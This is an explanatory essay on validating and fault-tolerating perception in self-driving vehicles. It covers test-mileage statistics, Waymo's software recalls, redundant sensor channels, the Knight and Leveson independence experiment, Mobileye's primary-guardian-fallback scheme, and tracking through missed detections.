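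Engineers can still prove narrower properties of smaller vision networks. If a network correctly recognises a pedestrian in one photograph, a solver may be able to prove that it will still do so when no pixel changes by more than a small, fixed amount. The proof covers more images than anyone could test, but they all look almost the same. It does not cover images in which the pedestrian has turned round, or in which a different pedestrian is wearing a darker coat.

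Developers can sometimes change a requirement so that it no longer needs machine learning. Salay and Czarnecki propose a decision gate at the start of development, under which engineers should not use machine learning for a safety requirement if they can specify it completely and program it acceptably. In their example, "detect all pedestrians within 10 meters" fails this test but "detect obstacles within 10 meters" passes it, because sensors and signal processing can find obstacles without classifying them. Every pedestrian is an obstacle, so the programmed function covers pedestrians too. This seems right for last-resort collision avoidance. It is less adequate for normal driving, where planning depends on whether the obstacle at the kerb is a litter bin or a child who may run.

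### Why test driving cannot confirm very low error rates

Without a proof or a full specification, developers depend on testing. Testing finds common errors well, but showing that dangerous errors are rare requires driving enormous distances.

Suppose a vehicle fails at a constant rate of p per kilometre and one failure does not affect the next. The chance that it drives n kilometres without failing is

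(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn).

At 95% confidence, engineers can rule out any failure rate p that would give less than a 5% chance of driving n kilometres without a failure. Setting e^(−pn) = 0.05 gives pn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, so the upper limit on the rate is about 3/n. After 3,000 kilometres without a failure, engineers can claim only that the rate is at most about one per 1,000 km. The true rate may be far lower, but the record is too short to show it. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

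Kalra and Paddock (2016), of the US research institute RAND, applied this reasoning to road deaths in *Driving to Safety*. The American rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so

n = 3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles,

or about 440 million km. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Even if nobody died, the developer could then claim only to be no worse than human drivers. Measuring the rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, because an estimate that precise needs roughly 96 deaths.

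Real test programmes are much smaller. According to the California State Assembly, all permit holders in the state drove a combined total of a little over 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025. At that pace, 275 million miles would take about 30 years, and the total combines vehicles from many companies. Waymo's commercial service has driven far more, with 61.5 million miles in a count starting in 2023. If a vehicle covered that distance without a death, the record would support an upper limit of only about 4.9 deaths per 100 million miles, more than four times the human rate in the RAND calculation.

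The calculation also assumes that the vehicle and its surroundings stay the same. Developers release software far more often than once every twelve years, and each release weakens that assumption and, strictly speaking, resets the count to zero.

Kalra and Paddock did not conclude that safety is unknowable. They called for other methods to supplement test driving, and developers have several.

**Simulation** can make dangerous events more common than they are on the road. If another car cuts in dangerously once every 10,000 km, a simulator can produce a cut-in every kilometre, and engineers divide the resulting crash rate by 10,000. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained simulated road users to create such situations and reported evaluating vehicles 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. At the upper end, 275 million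 miles fall to 2,750. The result is valid only for the simulated world. If simulated pedestrians are easier to detect than real ones, or simulated drivers never do something that real drivers do, the estimate is wrong however many miles the engineers simulate.

Scenario tests break the crash rate into parts. If scenario i occurs f_i times per kilometre and the vehicle crashes in a share p_i of those cases, then

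crashes per km = Σ f_i · p_i.

Developers use recorded traffic to estimate how often each scenario occurs, and tests on a track or in simulation to estimate the share of cases that end in a crash. Say a pedestrian steps out suddenly once every 5,000 km, and developers want this scenario to cause at most one crash per 100 million km. The vehicle may then crash in no more than one case in 20,000. By the 3/n rule, showing this takes 60,000 different trials without a crash, which is too many for a test track but practical in a simulator. The method's weakness is that the calculated sum leaves out any scenario nobody thought of, even if that scenario adds a great deal to the real crash rate.

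Engineers can also take into account what they knew before the test. Suppose they are 90% sure that a vehicle has a tenth of the human death rate, and give the other 10% to the possibility that it has ten times the human rate. By Bayes' rule, about 7 million miles without a death would raise their confidence in the safer figure to 95%. That is a fortieth of the RAND distance. If the worse possibility is only twice the human rate, they need about 36 million miles, because driving without a death is then weaker evidence against it. The required distance depends heavily on the starting assumptions, which are usually chosen by the developer who wants to launch. Prior evidence is most convincing when an outsider can check it, such as results from testing the same software on similar streets.

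### Narrowing the ODD and repairing the software

Some errors appear only after release, however good the tests. The operator can then narrow the ODD, which is quick and does not require knowing why the vehicle erred. Developers can instead repair the software and keep the service running, but only if they diagnose the error correctly. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, has done both repeatedly. It reports safety defects as recalls to the US vehicle regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), even when the remedy is only a software update.

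| Recall | Vehicles | Error | Measures taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers | Newer software |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Passing stopped school buses | Software update |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Driving into flooded lanes on faster roads | Limits by weather and location |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Driving into freeway construction zones | Freeway limits, then a software update |
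| November 2026 | 4,488 | Driving in closed freeway lanes | No freeway trips |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Moving off against a police officer's signal | Software update |

The first four counts come from the filings. The figure of 1,212 comes from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), which covers software older than the release of 7 November 2024, so Waymo had replaced the faulty version months before it filed. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives 4,488 for each of the November 2026 recalls and cites the recall documents. The Machine Record, a register of robot incidents, notes a press report with the figure 3,871, which matches the June filing and may have been copied from it.

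**School buses.** In the US, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and wait until the lights go off. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its vehicles sometimes stopped or slowed and then drove on too early. Waymo had designed them to keep out of the way of priority vehicles such as buses. On 20 August 2025 it released software with a new method for predicting other road users' intentions, and this method sometimes classified the Waymo vehicle as blocking the bus. The feature for making way was older, but the error appeared only with the new release, so millions of miles driven with earlier software had not revealed it.

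Waymo noticed the first known case on 22 September, found the cause in October and updated every affected vehicle between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. This was fast for a repair, partly because Waymo owns all the vehicles and does not have to call in customers.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a remedy works, because most of the reported incidents had happened after the repair. The repair did not end the violations, but it may still have reduced them. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the fix, and roughly nine months of school followed before the query. If the repair had cut monthly violations by two-thirds, 60% of all violations would still have come after it, even with no growth in the fleet.

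At least one later violation had a different cause. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. The vehicle stopped for the bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the vehicle drove past. No change to the prediction software would have prevented this, but a rule against moving off while the stop arms are out might have.

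Austin's school district, which had documented 19 incidents, had asked for the simpler measure of stopping Waymo's cars from driving at the usual pick-up and drop-off times. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from an NHTSA official to Waymo on 24 November 2025, refers to this request. Limiting operating hours would have prevented nearly all encounters with loading buses, whatever the cause of the error, but Waymo would have lost its business during those hours on school days.

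Engineers can judge the next repair by applying the 3/n rule to encounters with stopped buses instead of kilometres. Waymo would need about 3,000 consecutive encounters without a violation, all with the same software, to show with 95% confidence that its vehicles illegally pass fewer than one in 1,000 stopped buses.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo vehicle reached a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), it detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. The vehicle had detected the hazard but made the wrong decision, so more pictures of floods in the detector's training set would not have corrected the error. A better estimate of depth might have helped, but a vehicle can stop for possibly impassable water without one.

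On the same day, Waymo narrowed the ODD to exclude times and places where faster roads were more likely to flood, using weather-based controls and changes to its maps. The National Academies warn that a vehicle that uses its own sensors to decide whether it is inside its ODD will sometimes be wrong, since the decision may depend on the same imperfect perception it uses to drive. A control centre that follows the weather can instead act before the vehicle reaches the water.

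But a limit on use works only if it is wide enough. About a month later, Waymo suspended its whole service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and vehicles driving into flooded areas (SFist, 2026). When Waymo filed the recall in May, it was still working on a permanent remedy.

**Freeway construction zones.** Six times in April 2026, Waymo vehicles in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records that Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the vehicles received information about closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Some of the May errors may have been errors of perception, but Waymo also found that the software gave too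 much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again and this time changed the software. The update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority and made vehicles slow down when they might be in one. Freeway trips resumed from 25 June.

The errors returned in the autumn. Rivers, citing the recall documents, counts eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* describes the two that led to California's ban. On 5 November, three vehicles entered a construction zone, and on 6 November another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic. On 11 November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless vehicles from all California freeways. The department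 cited an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, which adds that the incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and corrective actions. Waymo also stopped freeway trips in its other cities and filed the closed-lanes recall on 19 November, before it had finished a remedy. It reported no collisions or injuries.

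These counts do not show whether the June update reduced the error rate, because they do not include the number of freeway miles driven or closures passed. The autumn cases do show that vehicles still made dangerous errors after the update, and that map-based limits are not enough on freeways. An operator can mark planned roadworks on a map in advance but not a rolling police roadblock, whereas keeping vehicles off freeways altogether avoids both.

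**Police signals.** The other November recall followed a collision on 8 May 2026 at a junction where officers were directing traffic. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), a Waymo vehicle stopped when an officer signalled it to. Crossing traffic then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the vehicle moved off and hit a car that emerged from behind a large obstruction. The vehicle had recognised the signal, so more training pictures of police officers would probably not have helped. The software needed to keep treating the signal as valid after the officer went out of view.

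The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported that Waymo completed the update on 6 November, almost six months after the crash. Waymo could hardly have narrowed the ODD in the meantime without stopping the service, because an officer may have to direct traffic at any junction at short notice.

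## Tolerance through redundant and diverse perception

A vehicle can tolerate a camera network's failure to detect a pedestrian if another channel, such as a radar or lidar with its own software, still detects the person. A second copy of the camera network would not help, because it would miss the same person in the same image. Copies protect against broken hardware, which is a smaller problem than functional insufficiencies such as the missed pedestrian. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (Fu, Seemann and colleagues, 2024) examines more than 2,500 occasions in 2021 on which test vehicles in California stopped driving themselves. Functional insufficiencies caused them five times as often as faults did. To cover insufficiencies, channels need diversity, meaning deliberate differences in their sensors, software or training data.

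### Voting

Under an "M out of N" voting rule, the vehicle acts if at least M of its N channels report an object. Raising M reduces false alarms but increases misses. Suppose each of three channels misses 1 in 1,000 pedestrians and reports a person at 1 in 1,000 empty crossings. Assume for now that their errors are independent.

| Rule | Pedestrians missed | False alarms at empty crossings |
|---|---|---|
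| One channel alone | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Act if any of the three reports a person | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 3 in 1,000 |
| Act if two of the three do | 3 in 1,000,000 | 3 in 1,000,000 |
| Act only if all three do | 3 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |

Automotive IQ's *The first level-3 automated vehicle is on the road* calls the one-out-of-N arrangement the "safest" and N-out-of-N the "least safe". This ranking is right for missed detections but reverses for false alarms. Two out of three is the usual compromise because no single channel can cause either kind of error.

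*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025), by BMW engineers and their partners, describes such a vote in detail. It presents the safety method behind a BMW system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. In its simplified example, the car in front swerves around a vehicle that has stopped partly in the lane. A camera channel, a radar channel and a lidar channel each track the obstacle, calculate the distance the BMW needs to stop, and request emergency braking if the obstacle is closer than that. The BMW brakes if at least two channels request it. A separate "comfort" channel handles ordinary driving, and the vote matters only when that channel has not reacted enough.

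### Fusion

A vote throws information away. If the camera and the lidar each find weak signs of a pedestrian, both may stay below their own threshold, and the vote is nil to two. Fusion software combines the evidence before deciding. Say there is a pedestrian at 1 in 101 such places, so the odds are 1 to 100. The camera image is 10 times as likely if somebody is there as if nobody is, and the lidar points are 20 times as likely. Either sensor alone leaves the odds well below even. Together they give

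(1/100) × 10 × 20 = 2,

or two to one in favour of a pedestrian.

Fusion also improves measurements. If the camera puts her at 42 metres with a standard error of 2 metres, and the lidar puts her at 40 metres with a standard error of 0.2, the best estimate weights each reading by the inverse square of its error:

(42/2² + 40/0.2²) / (1/2² + 1/0.2²) ≈ 40.02 metres.

The camera's two-metre error almost disappears from the fused estimate. But if a reflection has shifted the lidar reading by five metres and the software still assumes an error of 0.2 metres, the estimate is wrong by nearly five metres. Fu and colleagues describe fusion that changes the sensors' weights with the situation, favouring the camera in clear weather and the radar in rain. This helps as long as the software identifies the situation correctly.

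Multiplying the 10 by the 20 is valid only if the two sensors' errors are independent. If wet leaves can produce a person-like shape in both sensors' data, the true odds are lower than two to one. Fusion therefore relies on the same assumption as the voting table, though that assumption is harder to notice inside a trained network.

### Ensembles and different training data

Ensembles of networks offer diversity without extra sensors. In *Mitigating potential deviations*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and Popov list ways to make the networks differ, including different training sets, network designs, training objectives and development tools. In bagging, developers train the networks in parallel, each on its own random draw from the data. In boosting, they train the networks one after another, and train each new network more heavily on the examples that earlier ones got wrong.

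How much an ensemble gains depends on how far its members err together. If M networks estimate a distance, each with error variance σ², and any two of them have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/M.

With ρ = 0.5, five networks cut the variance by 40%, and infinitely many would cut it by only 50%. Networks that share a camera are likely to be correlated, since low sun blinds all of them at once. An ensemble is therefore better at reducing random errors from a particular training run than at making up for what the sensor cannot register.

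Bloomfield and colleagues also report trials with a radio-controlled model car in which they split the driving task between networks. One network classified the car's position as on a straight or in a corner and selected a steering network specialised for it. In offline tests this did significantly better than a single network, but the first network sometimes selected the wrong steering network. Only one steering network is active at a time, so no other network outvotes a wrong selection.

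Channels that run different driving software can differ in more useful ways. Fu and colleagues ran three complete driving channels (Baidu's Apollo, Autoware.Auto and comma.ai's openpilot) through the same simulated scenario. Even advanced channels had weaknesses that the vehicle could have covered by switching at the right moment to another, possibly less advanced, channel. None of the channels steered the simulated car, so the experiment suggests that switching could help but does not show that a vehicle would switch at the right moment.

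### What independence would buy

Suppose a camera channel and a lidar channel each miss 1 in 10,000 pedestrians. The case for expecting the pair to miss only 1 in 100 million has four premises:

1. Each channel can do the whole job alone.
2. Engineers can measure how often each channel errs.
3. A miss by one channel makes a miss by the other no more likely.
4. The rule that combines the channels adds no dangerous errors of its own.

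It is difficult to build redundant channels that can each do the whole perception task. Besides misses and false alarms, *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) lists errors of meaning, such as reporting the wrong colour for a traffic light. Lidar and radar cannot tell red from green, so a vehicle with a camera channel and a radar-lidar channel relies on the camera alone to tell whether a signal requires it to stop, however good its redundancy is for solid objects.

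Measuring each channel is the strongest part of the argument, and Werling and colleagues show why. In their example, engineers record 1,000 encounters with pedestrians, and three sensors fail to detect the person in time 0, 1 and 2 times. The estimated failure rate after k failures in n encounters is (k + 1)/(n + 2), which gives 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. The two-out-of-three vote fails when at least two sensors do:

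p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 0.000011.

Engineers would need about 100,000 successful stops to support the same figure by testing the finished car as a black box, so redundancy appears to have cut the testing by a factor of 100. For the stopped vehicle in the traffic jam, the paper's limit is one failure in two million encounters. One encounter occurs every 50 hours of driving, so a direct test would take about 100 million hours.

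All of that saving comes from the third premise. If the lidar shares just 1% of the camera's misses, the pair misses

1/10,000 × 1/100 = 1 in 1,000,000

pedestrians, a hundred times as many as independence predicts. Errors that several channels make together because of a shared weakness or a shared hard input are common-cause errors, and they soon dominate. If engineers make the lidar ten times better but it still misses those same pedestrians, the joint rate stays at one in a million.

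Engineers also cannot easily check how many misses the channels share. By the 3/n rule, showing that the lidar shares at most 1% of the camera's misses takes about 300 camera misses, none of them shared. At one miss per 10,000 encounters, that means 3 million encounters. Showing that the share is as low as independence implies, 1 in 10,000, would take 30,000 camera misses and 300 million encounters, as many as testing the joint rate of 1 in 100 million directly. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli of NASA similarly argued that experiments cannot justify assuming independence where the required reliability is extremely high, and that the subjective arguments for it are too weak to make it an axiom.

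### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

The classic evidence on independence comes from ordinary software. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program and the computer takes a majority vote of the outputs. Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that the versions fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, published in the 1980s. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from one specification and were told not to discuss it. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment.

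Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million more tests and compared the results with a heavily tested reference version. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests. Had the programs failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened on about 126 tests. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

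Some pairs were far worse than that average. One program from Virginia failed 323 tests and one from Irvine failed 936. If their failures had been independent, the expected number in common would have been less than one, but the Irvine program failed all 323 tests that the Virginia program failed.

About half of the 45 faults appeared in more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which is correct in theory but fails in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Three points lie on a line when the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and other programmers considered only one of these cases. Neither mistake came from an ambiguity in the specification.

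The published counts also show how much voting would have gained, averaged over every possible pair and trio of programs.

| | Failures per million tests | If failures were independent |
|---|---|---|
| One program | 702 | 702 |
| Both programs of a pair fail | 13 | 0.4 |
| At least two of a trio fail | 37 | 1.1 |

Voting among three would have reduced failures by a factor of 19. If the failures had been independent, the factor would have been more than 600. A nineteenfold improvement is well worth having, but a safety case that assumed independence would understate the failure rate more than thirtyfold.

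Knight and Leveson tested only one small application, with programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, and did not conclude that N-version programming is ineffective. Some supporters of the technique still attacked the study, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, experiments sponsored by NASA, the nuclear industry and others have replicated the correlation between failures.

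N-version programming used to be too expensive for all but a few critical systems. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with it again now that language models can write versions cheaply. Versions from a single language model are presumably less likely to differ than programs written by students 2,000 miles apart.

### Why separate channels find the same things hard

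In 1985 Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had proposed a model that explains such results without any contact between the developers. Some inputs are simply harder than others. Let θ(x) be the probability that a newly developed channel fails on input x. One channel then fails with probability E[θ], the average of θ over all inputs. Two channels from separate developers fail together with probability

E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

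The first term is the value under independence. The second is the variance of difficulty, which is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose 1 pedestrian in 1,000 is hard to detect, for example because they are crouching beside a car. Each channel misses 10% of the hard cases and none of the others, so each misses 1 pedestrian in 10,000 overall. Both channels miss 10% of 10%, or 1%, of the hard cases, which is 1 pedestrian in 100,000. Multiplying their overall miss rates, as if the failures were independent, would give 1 in 100 million. The pair's miss rate is 1,000 times higher than that, even though neither channel influenced the other and no developer copied another's mistake.

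The model assumes that both channels come from the same kind of development. Channels with different sensors can have different difficulty functions, and then

E[θ₁θ₂] = E[θ₁]E[θ₂] + Cov(θ₁, θ₂).

The covariance can be negative. Darkness impairs a camera but not a lidar, which supplies its own light. If one channel erred only in the dark and the other only on dark clothing in full sunshine, the two would never err together, which is better than if their errors were independent. This is the best argument for combining different kinds of sensor instead of adding networks behind one camera. Other conditions raise the covariance. Thick fog weakens both camera and lidar, and a parked van hides a child from every sensor that needs a clear line of sight.

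Learned channels share further causes of failure. If the labelling instructions omit people on scooters, a camera network and a lidar network can both learn to ignore them, even though one trains on pixels and the other on laser points. There is less direct evidence on learned components than on hand-written programs. Bloomfield and colleagues cite 1990s studies of character recognition, which found that planned differences in training can increase diversity, and that it matters whether two networks fail with the same wrong answer or with different ones. Two networks that both read a 3 as an 8 outvote a third that reads it correctly, but they form no false majority if their wrong answers differ. Bloomfield and colleagues advise putting sensors from different manufacturers on independent channels and not assuming that failures are independent.

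Werling and colleagues try to model the dependence between sensor errors. Engineers list conditions that might affect the sensors, such as rain, speed or the angle of the obstacle, measure their effect on a test track and put the important ones into a statistical model of the whole car. The errors then have to be independent only among encounters with the same rain, speed and angle, which is a much weaker assumption. A condition that has little effect on each sensor still belongs in the model if it affects several. Rain also makes the road slippery, so late detection and long stopping distances tend to occur together. The method accounts only for the common causes that engineers list, and the model still treats errors from any other common cause as independent.

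### Mobileye's two channels

Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance and self-driving systems, bases its safety argument on redundant perception. Its *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) describes two completely separate self-driving systems, one using cameras and the other radar and lidar, and claims that this makes the vehicle both safer and quicker to deploy. Each system has to find everything and build a full model of the surroundings. In the more common design, cameras, radar and lidar each supply part of a single picture, so losing one leaves a gap.

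The claim of quicker deployment depends on arithmetic like that in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020). Human drivers cause an injury about once in 50,000 hours, and the paper sets a target of one dangerous sensing failure in 10 million hours. It is infeasible to test for that rate directly, but feasible to test a subsystem for a rate of one failure in 10,000 hours. Two independent subsystems with that rate would fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. This is ten times rarer than the target requires, which allows for some dependence, but the second subsystem may share at most one in 1,000 of the first one's failures. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, the average pair of programs shared nearly one in 50.

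A combination of cameras and lidars should tolerate errors better than two programs that receive identical input, but how much better is an open question. The journalist Junko Yoshida raised a version of it in *Can Mobileye Validate 'True Redundancy'?* (2018). After a demonstration in Jerusalem, Yoshida wrote that the bigger questions were how anybody can be sure that the sensors' information is accurate and how developers validate the safety of the whole system.

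*MTBF Model for AVs* (2022), a later paper with co-authors from Mobileye, points out that a perception error causes a collision only in a critical situation, and that other components may mask it. Using data from German highways, the paper calculates that an error rate below 1 in 100,000 would be enough to keep collisions to one in a million hours. This result relaxes the target for perception, but the paper doesn't measure how often two channels fail together.

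In *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) concede that a good average is not enough and also require eliminating "unreasonable risk". According to Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond” / Amnon Shashua @ CES 2025*, Mobileye has its developers find and remove reproducible errors, such as failing to react to a baby lying on the road, and relies on redundancy for the rare errors that nobody can predict or reproduce.

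This division makes sense if testing removes shared errors at least as well as others. But Knight and Leveson raise the possibility that testing most easily catches faults unique to one program, which would leave a disproportionate share of common faults, those that several programs have. If the same holds for perception, the rare errors that Mobileye leaves to redundancy are the ones redundancy is least effective against.

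### Decisions without a majority

Majority voting works for yes-or-no questions such as "brake now?", but many driving decisions have more than two options. For example, when three channels encounter a fallen tree, one may plan to pass on the left, another to pass on the right and the third to stop. Each plan may be safe, but there is no majority, and averaging the first two would steer the vehicle into the tree. Fu and colleagues consider majority voting unsuitable for diverse channels because they disagree like this even when all of them work properly.

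One remedy is inexact voting, which counts plans as equal if they are similar enough. Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues (2026), in *Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems*, model a motorway vehicle that votes this way among three complete channels. If no two plans are similar enough, the vehicle carries out a stored stopping manoeuvre, even if nothing was wrong with any of the plans. If two faulty channels agree, the voter accepts their unsafe plan. If two channels stop producing plans, the vehicle follows the third and cannot detect if that one fails too.

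Mobileye's remedy is its primary-guardian-fallback scheme. A primary subsystem proposes a plan, a guardian checks whether it is safe, and a fallback supplies another plan if the guardian rejects the first. The guardian therefore makes a yes-or-no decision instead of choosing among many possible plans. According to Driving Vision News, the scheme is meant to ensure that the system fails only when at least two subsystems fail. Checking the possible combinations of failures confirms that it does.

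| Subsystems in error | What the vehicle does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Primary | Guardian rejects the bad plan; vehicle follows the fallback | Safe |
| Guardian | Guardian rejects a good plan; vehicle follows the fallback | Safe |
| Fallback | Vehicle follows the primary | Safe |
| Primary and guardian | Guardian approves a bad plan | Unsafe |
| Primary and fallback | Guardian rejects one bad plan; vehicle follows another | Unsafe |
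| Guardian and fallback | Guardian rejects a good plan; vehicle follows a bad one | Unsafe |
| All three | Guardian approves a bad plan | Unsafe |

The system is unsafe when at least two of the three err, so its failure rate follows the same formula as a two-out-of-three vote. It also has the same weakness. If the primary and guardian use the same description of the surroundings and it omits a pedestrian, the guardian will approve a path that hits the pedestrian. Drago and colleagues therefore give the checking subsystem its own model of the environment in a closely related design, and they still allow for causes that disable two or three subsystems together. Werling and colleagues say that BMW's actual system strongly resembles Mobileye's scheme. It drives on a fusion of all sensors and switches to a safe fallback path if at least two single-sensor channels report a violated safety limit.

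### The case for cameras alone

Tesla's driving software relies on cameras and does not use lidar. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, has argued that when radar or lidar contradicts the cameras, the software must choose which sensor to rely on, and that this ambiguity makes driving less safe. Cameras are also the only sensor a vehicle must have, because road markings, signs and traffic lights are designed to be seen. A company that uses one kind of sensor can devote all its data and computing to it, and its cars are cheaper.

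Knight and Leveson note that redundancy can make a system less reliable because there are more parts to fail. A majority vote also cannot resolve a disagreement between two channels. Bloomfield and colleagues describe a converted golf cart that measured distance with both a lidar and a stereo camera. Its designers had to trust one more than the other, so they relied on the lidar and used the camera as a check, which lost part of the benefit of having both.

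But when sensors conflict, at least one of them is wrong, and removing the lidar does not correct the camera. If the camera misses a pedestrian, a camera-only vehicle has no sign of the error, whereas a second sensor offers a chance to slow down. Developers can also use the disagreement as an alarm.

Whether an extra sensor helps depends on how many false alarms it causes. Suppose a vehicle meets a pedestrian every 500 metres and its cameras miss 1 in 10,000. In a million kilometres, it misses 200 people. Adding a lidar that catches 99% of them, and braking if either sensor detects someone, reduces the misses to two. If the lidar also causes one needless braking per 1,000 km, the vehicle brakes needlessly 1,000 times, or about five times for each miss prevented. Most people would accept that trade. With a cheap radar that causes a needless braking every 10 km, there are about 500 for each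 miss prevented. If one in 500 leads to a rear-end collision, the radar causes about one crash for each miss it prevents. Musk's argument would then be a serious objection to that radar, or to a rule that gives it equal weight. It would be much weaker against a good lidar, or against software that uses the radar only for what it measures well, such as the speed of the car ahead.

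## Tolerance through planning that allows for perception errors

A vehicle can also tolerate a perception error without a second sensor or other extra hardware if the stages after the detector allow for wrong or incomplete information. The tracker can bridge a gap in the detections, and the planner can leave more room around anything doubtful. These measures work only if perception has picked up some trace of the object.

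### Tracking objects through missed frames

A tracker predicts where each known object should be in the next frame and looks for a detection nearby. If it finds one, it corrects the object's position. If not, it moves the object along its predicted path, so the planner still receives an estimated position for a pedestrian whom the detector misses in one frame.

Developers have to decide how long the tracker keeps an object that the detector no longer reports. *NOVA* (2026), a 3D object tracker, sets the limit at 30 frames, as a compromise between losing hidden objects and keeping false ones. At ten frames a second, that would be three seconds, during which a vehicle at 40 km/h travels 33 metres.

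A fixed limit treats a pedestrian seen for five seconds like a ghost that appeared once. Many trackers instead store a probability r that the object exists, and update it in every frame with Bayes' rule:

new r = r · P(E | object) / [r · P(E | object) + (1 − r) · P(E | no object)],

where E is the evidence from that frame. In *Seg2Track++* (2026), the evidence includes the detector's confidence and whether something blocks the view. Matching detections raise the probability, missing ones lower it, and the tracker drops the object once the probability falls below a threshold.

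Suppose a detector reports a real pedestrian in 90% of frames and falsely reports one at an empty spot in 5%, and the odds that somebody is there start at 1 to 100. Each detection multiplies the odds by 18, and each miss multiplies them by about 0.105. Three detections in a row raise the probability from 1% to 15%, then 76%, then 98%. If three misses follow, it falls to 86%, then 39%, then 6%. When a van passes in front of the pedestrian, a miss is likely whether or not she is still there, so it should barely lower the probability.

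The tracker in *A New Architecture for Neural Enhanced Multiobject Tracking* (2024) declares an object above one threshold and deletes it below a second, lower one. A planner could use the range between them, for example by easing off the accelerator at 39% and braking at 86%.

The calculation treats errors in successive frames as independent. If the same cause, such as the coat that blends into the hedge, hides a woman in all three frames, the tracker still lowers the probability that she is there to 6% and may delete her track.

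Trackers smooth the estimated size of an object in a similar way. *Lidar-based Tracking of Traffic Participants with Sensor Nodes in Existing Urban Infrastructure* (2025) describes a roadside system that gradually discounts old measurements, so that one wrong box hardly changes the estimate. With a discount factor of 0.92, the estimated size could still grow as more of an object came into view, but from 0.95 upward the estimates began to get stuck. The system also lowers an object's existence probability when its box changes shape rapidly. This helps against ghost objects, but it might also lower the probability for a person pushing a bicycle, because their outline changes as they turn.

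### When the class is in doubt

A perception system can mislabel an object that is real and well tracked. Salay and Czarnecki propose running their programmed obstacle detector alongside the learned pedestrian detector, a design they call a safety envelope. The programmed part keeps the vehicle from hitting any obstacle, even an unclassified one, and the learned part improves the driving within that limit.

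The planner still needs an object's class to judge how much room to leave. Salay and Czarnecki suggest that when the learned detector reports a pedestrian with low confidence, the software should treat the object as a pedestrian if it is under eight feet (2.4 metres) tall, since pedestrians are shorter than that. The software will then mistake many litter bins for pedestrians, but not lorries or lamp posts.

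They call applying the rule to every object unrealistic, and a rough calculation supports this. Suppose a street has 50 objects under eight feet tall per kilometre, and the vehicle slows from 40 to 30 km/h for 20 metres at each one it treats as a pedestrian. If it treated all 50 this way, it would drive the whole kilometre at 30 km/h and take 30 seconds longer. If it slowed only for two objects whose classification was uncertain, the delay would be about 1.2 seconds, ignoring the time spent changing speed.

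The rule has no effect when the detector is confidently wrong, so developers have to check that the detector's confidence scores match how often it is right. The rule also can't settle every decision. For example, if the vehicle is bound to hit either a pedestrian or a bin, it has to distinguish between them.

Some misclassifications are much more dangerous than others. Hoss and colleagues describe a measure called incurred severity, which takes the planner into account. It is the worst harm that the planner's action could cause given the perceived scene, minus the worst harm given a correct description. If the planner passes a pedestrian just as slowly when perception labels her a cyclist, the error may add no harm. The original case study covered only misclassifications, not missed objects or wrong positions.

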